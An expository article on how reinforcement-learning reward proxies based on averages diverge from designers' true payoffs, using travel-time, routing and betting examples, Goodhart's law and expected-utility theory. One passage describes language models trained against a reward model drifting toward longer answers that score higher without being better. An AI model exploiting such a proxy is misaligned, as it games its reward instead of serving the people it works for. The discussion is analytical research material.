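# Reward proxies that diverge from the true objective when outcomes are random and payoffs are uneven

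## How a proxy based on averages can choose the wrong policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards chosen by its designer. The true objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. This is often hard to write down exactly or awkward to train on, so the agent usually optimises a simpler quantity, called a proxy, instead. Very often the proxy is an average, such as the average time taken or the average number of points scored. If outcomes are random and the designer's gains and losses are not proportional to the outcome, an agent can optimise such an average perfectly and still do something its designer would have rejected.

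Researchers have proposed four main solutions to this problem. Some write the designer's real payoff into the reward. Some replace the average with a measure of risk, for instance conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases. Others distrust the reward and limit how hard the agent may optimise it. A fourth group trains the agent to dislike risk in general. These proposals are easier to compare once the different ways a proxy can fail are clear.

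### Where the average comes in

Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, sets out the standard model. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves, partly by chance, to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule that says which action, or which probabilities of actions, the agent takes in each state. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one episode, that is, one run of the task from start to finish. (Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, so that a reward $k$ steps further off counts only $\gamma^k$ as much.) The usual aim of training is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected return,

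$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G],$$

where $G$ is the return and $\mathbb{E}$, the expected value, is the average over everything that chance might do, with each possibility counting in proportion to its probability.

Many learning algorithms average over possible outcomes before the agent chooses an action. For every state and action, they keep an estimate of the expected return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. This estimate is the sum of the possible returns, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent does not keep the individual returns. A sure return of −28 and a lottery over returns that averages −28 have the same entry in the agent's table, so an agent that chooses by these entries ranks them equally.

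The designer may well have a nonlinear payoff function. A payoff function gives the value to the designer of each outcome, such as a finishing time. Under a threshold payoff, this value jumps at a single threshold, such as a deadline or a record. In one of Farhi's examples, a player needs a minimum number of points to reach the next stage of a game. Points beyond the minimum are worth nothing, so the sensible aim is to maximise the probability $P_{\pi}(G \geq \rho)$ that the return reaches the required level $\rho$. Farhi treats this as a learning problem in its own right.

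### One road and two trains

Suppose an agent plans a journey and receives a reward of −1 for every minute it takes, without discounting. Maximising expected return then means minimising expected travel time. The road takes 20 minutes when it is clear (probability 0.8) and 60 minutes when there is a jam (probability 0.2), so the average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes.

In the first variant, the alternative is a slow train that always takes 32 minutes, and the traveller has to arrive within 35. The agent takes the road because it is faster on average, at 28 minutes. The traveller has no use for the four minutes saved on average, and now has a 20% chance of missing the deadline, which the train would always meet.

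If a faster train always takes 27 minutes and the traveller's aim is instead to beat a record of 25 minutes, the agent takes the train because 27 is less than the road's average of 28. It then never beats the record, though it would do so 80% of the time by road.

The road and the proxy are the same in both variants. The agent accepts a gamble it should refuse in the deadline variant and makes the opposite mistake in the record variant. Further training does not help in either case because the agent has already found the policy with the best average.

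The deadline variant arises in everyday trip planning. Liu, Blandin and Samaranayake (2018), in *Stochastic on-time arrival problem in transit networks*, observe that most applications for planning public transport trips give the route with the least expected time. Someone with a flight to catch, however, cares more about a high probability of arriving on time. Transport researchers have studied how to maximize this probability for decades, under the name of the stochastic on-time arrival problem. Niknami and Samaranayake (2014), in *Tractable Pathfinding for the Stochastic On-Time Arrival Problem*, cite earlier work in which solving this problem made punctual arrival appreciably more likely than taking the path with the least expected time, and they give this as the reason to look for faster algorithms.

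### What a curved payoff does to spread

The general fact behind both variants is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. It compares two numbers: the average payoff of a random outcome, and the payoff of the average outcome. For a random outcome $X$ and a payoff function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \leq f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \ \text{ if } f \text{ is concave}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(X)] \geq f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \ \text{ if } f \text{ is convex}.$$

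The graph of a concave function is shaped like a cap, so a straight line between any two points on it lies on or below the graph. The graph of a convex function is shaped like a cup, so the line lies on or above it. The left-hand side of each inequality is what the designer gets on average, and the right-hand side is what the designer would get if the average outcome happened every time. The two sides are equal when $f$ is a straight line over the outcomes that can occur, or when the outcome is certain.

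The table below gives the expected payoff of the road and the two trains under five payoff functions, where $t$ is the travel time in minutes.

| Payoff | Road (20 or 60) | Slow train (32) | Fast train (27) | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-t$ (straight line) | −28 | −32 | −27 | fast train, road, slow train |
| $-t^2$ (concave) | −1,040 | −1,024 | −729 | fast train, slow train, road |
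| $600/t$ (convex) | 26 | 18.75 | 22.2 | road, fast train, slow train |
| 1 if $t \leq 35$, else 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | either train, then road |
| 1 if $t < 25$, else 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | road, then either train |

Under the concave payoff, each further minute hurts more than the one before. A trip that always took 28 minutes would score −784, but the road scores −1,040 on average. The difference of 256 is the variance of the road's travel time (the average squared distance from its mean). The road is therefore as bad as a trip that always takes about 32.2 minutes, so the slow train narrowly beats it. A traveller with this payoff is risk-averse, meaning that they do worse when travel time varies more around the same average.

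The convex payoff is a prize of 600 divided by the number of minutes. A traveller who takes the road earns 30 on a good day and 10 on a bad one. The average is 26, about what a certain trip of 23 minutes would earn. With this payoff, the traveller is risk-seeking and gains from variation in travel time. A traveller with a straight-line payoff is risk-neutral and indifferent to that variation. Under both curved payoffs, a shortfall and an equal surplus do not cancel out, but the asymmetry runs in opposite directions.

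A threshold payoff is neither concave nor convex over its whole range, so the effect of spread depends on where the average lies. If a trip of average length meets the deadline, it already earns the full payoff, and spread in trip lengths can only lower the expected payoff. If a trip of average length misses the record, it earns nothing, so spread cannot lower the expected payoff and may raise it.

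Wanting to meet a deadline is different from being risk-averse, even though both lead to the same choice between the road and the slow train. If the 60-minute jam were replaced with a coin toss between 20 minutes and 100, the road's average would still be 28 minutes and its spread would be larger. The chance of being late would nevertheless fall from 20% to 10%, because half of the former jams would become quick trips. A risk-averse traveller with the concave payoff $-t^2$ would be worse off, with an average payoff of −1,360 instead of −1,040.

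### When the average is a safe proxy

The average is still a good proxy when the payoff is a straight line, $f(t) = a + bt$, over the outcomes that can occur. The expected payoff is then $a + b\,\mathbb{E}[t]$, so the option with the best average time also has the best average payoff. For example, an employer who pays a courier by the minute and cares only about the wage bill has a straight-line payoff.

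Certainty also makes the average safe. When every option has one known outcome, the average is that outcome, and ranking options by time agrees with any payoff that falls as time rises. (With a threshold there may be ties, as between the two trains in the last two rows of the table.)

A third condition is that one option is at least as likely as another to arrive within any given time limit, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. If arriving earlier is never worse, the payoff function and the average both rank that option at least as high as the other, whatever the payoff function's exact form. For example, a toll lane that cut five minutes from the free road's journey in all traffic, making trips 15 or 55 minutes, would dominate the free road if the toll itself did not matter.

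The road and the slow train fail this condition. The road is more likely to meet any limit from 20 minutes up to just under 32, and the train is more likely to meet any limit from 32 up to just under 60. If the option with the better average does not dominate the other, there is some limit that the other option is more likely to meet, and a designer who cares only about that limit should choose the other option. So if a designer knows only that the payoff is never worse for arriving earlier, choosing by the average is guaranteed to be right only when the option with the better average dominates.

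A designer who knows only that the payoff is concave and falls with time can rank the fast train above the road, because the fast train has a better average and no spread. In the record example, no degree of this kind of risk aversion will move an agent off the fast train, even though the fast train never wins.

Discounting a constant penalty per minute makes the agent risk-seeking about time, even if the designer chose the discount factor for other reasons. If the agent receives −1 per minute and discounts by $\gamma$ per minute, a trip of $t$ minutes has a return of $-(1-\gamma^t)/(1-\gamma)$, which is convex in $t$ rather than linear. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the road has an expected return of about −14.1 and the fast train about −15.0, so the agent now takes the road. A designer who looked at the penalty per minute and expected the agent to minimise average time would have predicted the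 wrong choice.

### Two errors with different remedies

In both variants of the journey, the agent measures the right outcome, because travel time alone decides whether the traveller meets the deadline or beats the record. Its mistake is to count every minute equally, when the value to the traveller jumps at the 35-minute deadline or the 25-minute record.

Scoring the wrong thing is a separate error. If the reward counted only the minutes when the vehicle is moving, the agent might choose a connection with an hour's wait on a platform. Changing the curve would not prevent this, because a trip with 20 moving minutes and no wait has the same score as one with 20 moving minutes and an hour's wait, and any function of the score gives them the same value.

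To test whether a proxy has the wrong curve or the wrong measure, let $M(s)$ be the proxy's score of an outcome $s$, and $U(s)$ what the outcome is worth to the designer. If there is a function $f$ such that $U(s) = f(M(s))$ for every outcome, the error lies in the curve, and the designer can fix it by finding $f$ and applying it to the scores. If two outcomes with the same score differ in worth, no such function exists and the designer has to measure something else. As long as a better score never means a worse outcome, an error in the curve causes no wrong choices when outcomes are certain, because the option with the best score is also a best outcome. The wrong measure can lead to wrong choices even without randomness. Designers often don't know $U$ for enough outcomes to apply this test.

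In language model training, a proxy can fail because it measures the wrong thing. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements to score answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high scores produces longer answers that are no better. Replacing the average score with a cautious measure of risk would not help much here, because it would produce answers that are reliably long.

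### Where the two errors fall under Goodhart's law

Discussions of faulty proxies usually cite Goodhart's law, most often in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower remark about money at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, saying that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes how central banks in the early 1970s each targeted the measure of the money supply with the steadiest relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. The account calls Goodhart's remark a "humorous,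 throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the failures now called Goodhart's law into four types, which they acknowledge do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise, and the goal turns out lower than the proxy suggested. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the extremal type, selection leads to a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, either because the proxy was too simple a model to begin with, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, or because the world works differently in that region. In the causal type, the person using the metric intervenes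 in a way that breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who changes grades without changing what students learned. In the adversarial type, another agent with its own goals causes the failure. The standard story is that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them, though this may not have happened.

Scoring the wrong thing clearly fits the causal and adversarial types. Altering grades and breeding cobras both raise the score without serving the goal, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* classes its example of answer length as causal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the amount of harm depends on how often the gap between goal and measure takes extreme values. Over-optimising the measure may be merely useless for the goal or actively harmful to it.

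The error in the curve is harder to classify. It most resembles model insufficiency, for which Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a machine-learning system that assumes too simple a polynomial because the higher terms are small in the available data. Replacing a curved payoff with a straight line is the simplest case of this. A planner might make this error because, among roads whose travel times vary by similar amounts, a lower average does tend to go with better punctuality. The relationship fails only when the options include one whose travel time doesn't vary, such as a train.

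Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. On a strict reading, the road example is not a Goodhart effect, because a 20-minute trip meets the deadline and a 60-minute trip misses it whether or not anyone is optimising. The loss comes from averaging the minutes before comparing them with the deadline. A related objection, made in the forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, is that the taxonomy's regressional type does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad.

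Calling this a Goodhart problem matters mainly because the label suggests a remedy, and a common one is to optimise the proxy less hard. An agent that did so by tossing a coin between the road and the slow train would be late 10% of the time instead of 20%, but an agent that knew the payoff would never be late. In the record example, an agent that tossed a coin between the road and the fast train would beat the record 40% of the time, while one that knew the payoff would beat it 80% of the time.

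## Keeping expected reward and writing the true payoff into it

If an agent takes the road when its designer has a deadline to meet, it has averaged travel times instead of how much each travel time is worth to the designer. Supporters of this diagnosis would change only the reward and keep the rest of reinforcement learning. They can cite a theorem that gives the conditions under which averaging is correct, and a simple construction that lets existing learning algorithms maximise almost any payoff the designer can write down.

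### When averaging is the right thing to do

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising an average. A gamble here is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
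- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change their order. Someone who prefers the train to the road also prefers a coin toss between the train and a taxi to a coin toss between the road and the taxi.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

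A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when a utility function $u$ can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble $X$ with the higher expected utility $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$. These preferences determine $u$ except for its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

The proof also shows how to find $u$. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any outcome $x$ in between is as good as some gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise, so we set $u(x) = p$. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a larger gamble with its equivalent gamble without making the larger gamble better or worse. The result is a gamble between only the best and worst outcomes. Its probability of yielding the best outcome is the original gamble's expected utility, so gambles with higher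 expected utility are better.

The road from the earlier example is a gamble of this kind, with a 0.8 chance of the best time, so a traveller should take the 32-minute train if its utility is above 0.8. That utility is 0.7 if every minute counts equally, 0.805 if the disutility of a trip grows with the square of its length, and 1 if all that matters is arriving within 35 minutes. All three travellers maximise average utility and differ only in their utility curves.

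Replacing the average with something else means giving up at least one axiom. Bowling and colleagues mention work from 1953 that drops continuity and work from 1962 that drops completeness, and they note that independence made early readers sceptical of the whole theorem. But independence is hard to give up in a decision with several stages. If the first leg of a journey can take 10 or 20 minutes, independence means that a traveller who finished it in 10 can plan the rest without considering what would have happened after 20.

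*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates the theorem for reinforcement learning and notes the practical advantage that the designer can specify the reward separately from the mechanics of the environment. For example, a traveller can decide how bad it is to be late before knowing anything about the traffic.

### From one utility to a sum of rewards

The theorem assigns one number to a whole outcome, while a reinforcement learning agent collects many rewards along the way. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, connected the two with his reward hypothesis, which claims that all goals and purposes amount to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* (Taha) dates the hypothesis to 2004. It is influential enough that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and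 Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

Bowling and colleagues show how far the four axioms support it. Let $h$ be the history of everything that has happened so far, and let the reward for the next step be the change in utility that the step brings about:

$$r = u(h \text{ followed by the step}) - u(h).$$

The sum of these rewards is the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel. So an agent that maximises the expected sum also maximises expected utility. This requires only the four axioms, and in that sense the hypothesis holds for any goal that satisfies them.

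But this reward can depend on the entire history, which an agent with limited memory may not have. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to make the reward depend only on the latest step. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier found that an undiscounted sum of rewards requires an even stronger condition.

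A deadline doesn't satisfy the fifth axiom, because a 20-minute delay doesn't matter to a traveller with time to spare but makes one without it miss the deadline. Letting the agent see the relevant part of the history avoids this problem.

### Putting the payoff into the reward

Let $G$ be the original return, such as points scored or minus the minutes taken, and let $u$ now be the designer's payoff function. The construction has three steps:

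1. Add the return collected so far to the state. For a journey with a deadline, the time left does the same job.
2. Set every reward before the end of the episode to zero.
3. At the end, pay $u(G)$.

The agent's new return is $u(G)$, so maximising expected return now means maximising $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$. Any standard algorithm can be used on the new problem.

One extra number is enough because the final return is the sum of what the agent has collected and what it will collect. Two agents at the same place with the same running total face the same future and the same payoffs, however they got there. Adding the running total to the state is called state augmentation. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues call this total the "stock" in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). They trace the idea to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott, with a similar outline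 by Kreps in 1977.

Ávila Pires and colleagues study how including the stock in the state helps dynamic programming, the family of methods that work out a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. They prove that with the stock included, their version of dynamic programming can maximise any expected utility, as long as episodes have a maximum length and there is no discounting. Without the stock, it can do this only for utility functions that are straight lines or exponentials.

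One condition their proof needs closely resembles the independence axiom. If one policy is at least as good as another from every starting state, it must also be at least as good when the starting state is random. Every expected utility meets this condition, and dynamic programming can fail for an objective that doesn't.

Discounting causes trouble, particularly for thresholds. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which an agent can either wait, for no reward, or stop and collect a reward of 1. The designer wants the return to be above zero. Waiting one step and then stopping still meets this goal, because the discounted reward is positive. The same is true at every step, so the agent may wait forever and end up with zero. A limit on the number of steps removes the problem, and a journey with a fixed time budget has such a limit if every link takes at least some minimum time.

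### The probability of arriving on time

For a deadline, $u$ is 1 if the traveller arrives in time and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore the probability of arriving in time, so the new reward makes the agent maximise that probability.

Parmentier and Meunier (2014), in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures*, write the solution for travel times in whole minutes. Let $F_v(t)$ be the highest achievable probability of getting from place $v$ to the destination $d$ within $t$ minutes, and let $X_{vw}$ be the random time that the link from $v$ to $w$ takes. Then

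$$F_d(t) = 1, \qquad F_v(t) = \max_{w} \sum_{k=0}^{t} \mathbb{P}(X_{vw} = k)\, F_w(t-k).$$

A traveller at the destination has succeeded. Otherwise, the traveller has $t$ minutes left and compares the links to each next place $w$. If the link to $w$ takes $k$ minutes, $t-k$ minutes remain and the probability of success from there is $F_w(t-k)$. The probability of success using that link is the sum of these values for $k$ up to $t$, each weighted by the probability that the link takes $k$ minutes. Longer link times add nothing to the sum because they mean failure. The traveller takes the link with the largest sum. The solution is a policy that gives the next link for every combination of place and time left.

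Kobitzsch, Samaranayake and Schieferdecker (2014) point out in *Pruning Techniques for the Stochastic on-time Arrival Problem* that such a policy reaches the destination on time at least as often as the best route chosen in advance. The best policy sometimes sends a traveller around a loop. The recursion assumes that travel times on different links are independent. If a jam on one road makes a jam on the next more likely, the state also has to include what the traveller has learned about traffic.

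The same recursion works for other payoffs. The designer replaces the 1 at the destination with the value of arriving there with $t$ minutes left, and lets $t$ go below zero if a late arrival is still worth something. Parmentier and Meunier mention deliveries for which the penalty rises in steps as the delay grows.

### A journey in two stages

Suppose a traveller has 45 minutes in all. The first leg, to a station, takes 10 or 20 minutes with equal probability. From there the traveller can take the road or the 32-minute train. Working backwards from the station gives

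$$F_{\text{station}}(35) = \max(0.8,\ 1) = 1, \qquad F_{\text{station}}(25) = \max(0.8,\ 0) = 0.8,$$

where the first number in each bracket is for the road and the second for the train. With 35 minutes left the train is certain to arrive in time. With 25 left the train is certain to be late, and the road is the only chance. From the start of the journey,

$$F_{\text{start}}(45) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9.$$

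Always taking the road succeeds with probability 0.8, and always taking the train with probability 0.5. Tossing a coin at the station gives a probability in between, so a traveller without a watch can't do better than 0.8.

Here the agent needs both the true payoff and the ability to see how much time is left. An agent penalized per minute would ignore the time left even if it could see it, because the road is 4 minutes faster on average however much time remains. An agent that receives the true payoff but can't see the time left succeeds at most 80% of the time. With both, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, although its journeys average 45 minutes, compared with 43 for always taking the road.

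### Farhi's routing experiments

Farhi turns this recursion into a learning method, Reliable Reinforcement Learning, for agents that learn travel times by trial. The state contains the current junction and the time left, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for arriving within the time budget. The general version tracks the return still needed to reach a threshold.

The smaller test uses a 5×5 grid of junctions, numbered 0 to 24, with the destination at junction 24, in the corner opposite junction 0. Farhi drew each link's mean travel time at random between 1 and 5 units and its standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adjusts one entry in its table of estimates after every step.

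The learned policy depends on the time remaining. At node 12, in the middle of the grid, the best move is down when less than about 17 units remain and right when more remain. Farhi attributes this to the agent having enough time to take a longer but more reliable path. The switch may not matter much in practice, though. Farhi reports that the agent is almost certain to arrive even from node 6, which is further from the destination, with 18 units left, and that nearer nodes need less time. With 17 units left at node 12, the agent is therefore probably almost certain to arrive whichever of the two moves it makes.

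Farhi also uses the results to show how much extra time a more reliable trip requires. For a trip from node 0 to node 24, raising the time budget from 80 to 90 raises the probability of arriving on time from 0.36 to 0.84. These figures can't be in the units of the 5×5 grid, where the largest budget is 30 and a budget of 23 already makes arrival from node 0 nearly certain, so they are better read as an illustration of the trade-off. Kobitzsch and colleagues report a similar trade-off using GPS data from San Francisco. A traveller needed about 1.6 times the free-flow travel time for an even chance of arriving on time, 1.7 times for a 75% chance, and almost 3.9 times for certainty.

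Farhi does not compare the new policies with ones that minimise mean travel time. Farhi writes in the conclusion that reliable routing may prefer slightly longer paths, but does not report how much more often travellers on such paths arrive on time, and leaves benchmarking against routing methods without reinforcement learning to future work. The 5×5 grid might not have shown a large difference anyway. The shortest way across has eight links, so if link times are independent, the standard deviation of the total travel time is at most about 1.4 units. With so little spread, the route with the lowest mean time will often also be the most punctual.

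The recursion in the theory has no discounting, but Farhi trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per link, which makes a guaranteed arrival eight links away worth 0.92. The agent therefore slightly favors routes with fewer links, even when they are no more punctual.

For larger grids, Farhi replaced the table with a neural network and ran 30 environments in parallel on a workstation. Training took about 44 minutes on a 10×10 grid, five and a half hours on a 40×40 grid, and sixteen and a half hours on a 60×60 grid. The largest grid has 36 times as many junctions as the smallest and took about 23 times as long. Between the two, the time budget rose from 40 to 240 units and the training steps from 29 million to 800 million. These results show that the method can run at that size, but not that its routes are better than a simpler planner's.

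### The cost of a larger state

Adding the remaining time to the state multiplies the number of states. A planner that needed one decision per junction now needs one for each combination of junction and minutes remaining. On real road networks, the computation is slow even when the travel-time distributions are known, because each update combines whole probability distributions. Kobitzsch and colleagues report that it can take hours on large networks, and minutes on a San Francisco network of only 2,300 nodes.

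Better algorithms recover some of the lost speed. In the worst case, Parmentier and Meunier's method needs as many passes per junction as there are minutes in the longest trip, but it never needed more than 3.3 in their experiments. Kobitzsch and colleagues discard roads that are unlikely to belong to any sensible alternative route. They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude with little loss of quality, but their method no longer guarantees an optimal solution.

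Giving a neural network the extra input seems to do little harm to its performance. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) tested this on simulated robots that must reach goals while limiting a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, such as entering hazardous areas. In one car task with a cost budget of 25, an agent that tracked its running cost earned a return of 36.8, versus 36.7 for one that didn't. Its average cost was slightly higher, at 21.1 versus 19.2, but still within the budget.

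The larger state also lets one trained agent work with many payoffs, since the designer can change the starting budget without retraining. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this to make a single agent aim for different scores in the video game Pong. But training for many budgets can make an agent less reliable at staying within a particular one. In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's car task, an agent trained for a range of budgets exceeded a budget of 25 in 9.4% of episodes, while one trained only for that budget did so in 0.7%. The specialised agent was also more cautious, with a return of 30.1 compared with 33.3.

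### The cost of waiting for the reward

A penalty per minute gives the agent feedback at every step, while a single reward on arrival gives none until the journey ends. Early in training, most journeys may fail. Farhi needed tens of millions of episodes for a grid of 25 junctions.

Farhi fills in some table entries before learning starts. The probability is 1 at the destination and 0 anywhere else when no time is left. Learning then spreads backwards from these entries, one link at a time. Farhi's algorithm updates the entry for only one time budget after each link. But the time a link takes doesn't depend on the traveller's budget, so one observation could update the entries for every budget, which could make learning spread faster.

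Rewarding the agent with the change in utility at each step, as in Bowling and colleagues' construction, also helps when the payoff is a smooth curve. For example, if the payoff is the square root of the final score, the agent can receive the increase in the square root of its running total whenever it scores. This helps very little when the payoff depends on a threshold, because the payoff changes only when the running total crosses it.

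### The cost of having to know the payoff

The most serious objection is that the designer may not know $u$ well enough to write it down, and a threshold in the wrong place can be worse than no threshold. Suppose the traveller in the two-stage journey has 40 minutes but the designer wrote 45. After a quick first leg, the agent takes the train and arrives 2 minutes late. It succeeds only when the first leg is slow and the road is clear, which happens with probability 0.4. An agent that minimised average time would take the road and succeed with probability 0.8.

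Expected utility can account for an uncertain deadline if the designer knows that it is uncertain. If deadlines of 40 and 45 minutes are equally likely, arriving within 40 minutes is worth 1 and arriving between 40 and 45 is worth 0.5. With these payoffs the agent always takes the road. The uncertainty replaces one large drop in payoff with two smaller ones, and the expected value is calculated as usual. This only works for doubts that the designer can quantify. A designer who doesn't suspect that 45 is wrong will get the bad policy.

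Moghimi and Ávila Pires reduce how much the designer has to specify. In their method, the designer sets a budget $b$ for the total cost $C$, and the agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit on the expected excess, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-b,\,0)]$. Costs below the budget don't count. Internally the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\text{return} - \lambda \max(C-b,\,0),$$

which is an ordinary expected utility. The designer doesn't choose the price $\lambda$. The algorithm raises it while the average excess is above a small tolerance and lowers it otherwise.

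The usual approach limits the average cost instead, so low-cost episodes can offset very high-cost ones. In the car task with a budget of 25, an agent trained this way had an average cost of 24.4, within the budget, but exceeded 25 in 36.4% of episodes. The agent with the curved constraint exceeded it in 9.4%, for almost the same return (33.3 compared with 34.0). In the episodes that went over, its average cost was 31, compared with 46 for the other agent. The two agents had the same enlarged state and differed only in the curve, so this is fairly direct evidence for changing the payoff while keeping the average.

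A designer can also explore the trade-offs after training. In a harder car task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the agent separate budgets for hazards, for touching vases and for moving them. Raising only the hazard budget from 0 to 25 increased the return from about −0.3 to 2.4, while raising only the budget for moving vases increased it to 6.6. A designer who couldn't say beforehand how much a moving vase matters can decide after seeing these numbers. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that the method lacks a theoretical analysis. Their constraint as written also allows no excess at all, so the 9.4% also measures how far the trained agent falls short of its own objective.

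## Replacing the average with a measure of risk

Writing the true payoff into the reward changes the quantity being averaged, but other researchers would replace the average itself. Repeated betting is a persuasive example in their favor, because the strategy with the highest average payoff almost always ends in ruin.

### Betting on a favourable coin

Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet any part of their money on heads at even odds. A gambler who stakes everything doubles their money with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it all, so each round multiplies mean wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Any smaller stake gives a lower mean. After ten rounds, mean wealth is about 6.2 times the starting sum. But the gambler has money left only if all ten flips come up heads, which has a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The mean is high because in that rare case the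 gambler has 1,024 times the starting sum.

In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. A gambler who stakes a fraction $f$ each round multiplies their wealth by $1+f$ after heads and by $1-f$ after tails. Over many rounds about 60% of the flips are heads, so the logarithm of wealth grows per round by about

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

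The growth rate $g(f)$ is largest where its slope, $0.6/(1+f) - 0.4/(1-f)$, is zero, which gives $f = 0.2$ and $g(0.2) = 0.0201$, or about 2% a round. Mean wealth grows at 4% a round because a few lucky gamblers pull it up. With a stake of 40%, mean wealth grows by 8% a round while a typical gambler slowly loses money.

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tried this game on 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance and young finance professionals. Each started with $25 and had half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They were clearly told that it came up heads 60% of the time. Winnings were capped at $250, though players learned of the limit only when they came near it. Of the players, 28% went bust and 21% reached the limit. In simulations, a player who always bet the same fraction of their money, between 10% and 20%, reached the limit 95%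 of the time.

The experiment mostly shows that people without a rule for sizing their bets do badly. It doesn't give good reason to conclude that these players went bust by maximising their average winnings. Although eighteen of them staked everything on a single flip, the average stake was only 15%, many players thought it wise to bet more after a loss, and 41 bet on tails at some point, which also lowers the mean.

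Supporters of expected utility also have a good reply to the betting argument, which is that Kelly's $g(f)$ is itself the expected change in log wealth. The log of final wealth is the log of starting wealth plus the change in each round, so a gambler who maximises $g$ every round also maximises the expected log of final wealth. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would learn to stake 20% if its reward were the change in log wealth. On this view, the gambler who stakes everything is wrong to use that utility curve, but not wrong to average.

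The game that Haghani and Dewey ran capped winnings at $250. A player who staked everything on each of the first three flips survived them with probability 0.216, so their expected payout was at most $54. A player who steadily staked 10% to 20% of their money had an expected payout of just under $240. An agent that maximised the expected payout of the whole game would therefore bet cautiously, even with no logarithm in its objective.

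### What a designer can say without a payoff curve

This reply works only if the designer knows the curve. The logarithm isn't a safe default because, as Haghani and Dewey note, it implies more tolerance for risk than most people have. Someone who lends a gambler money may not know whether their own payoff is a logarithm, a square root or something else, but still be certain that they don't want to lose everything. A person planning ambulance routes could probably say that the slowest 5% of trips should average under 15 minutes, but they would struggle to say how many times worse a 20-minute trip is than a 10-minute one.

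The strongest reason to use a measure of risk is that the designer can say which bad outcomes matter and how much of the distribution they cover, without having to assign a value to every outcome. Four measures are in common use. They are easiest to compare on the earlier choice between the road (20 minutes, or 60 in a jam) and the 32-minute train, where the return $G$ is the negative of the travel time.

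The mean-variance criterion, which Harry Markowitz proposed for investors in 1952, subtracts a penalty for spread:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

The road's variance is 256, so it scores $-28 - 256\lambda$ against the train's −32. The train scores higher if $\lambda$ is above 4/256, or about 0.016. But variance also penalises better-than-average outcomes. For example, a second train might take 2 minutes half the time and 32 minutes otherwise. It is never slower than the ordinary train, but its times have a variance of 225, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ it scores −39.5, which is worse than the ordinary train's −32.

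Exponential utility uses the payoff function $1 - e^{-\alpha w}$. To express the result in minutes, one finds the certain return that has the same expected utility as the gamble:

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha G}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{\alpha}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) \quad \text{for small } \alpha.$$

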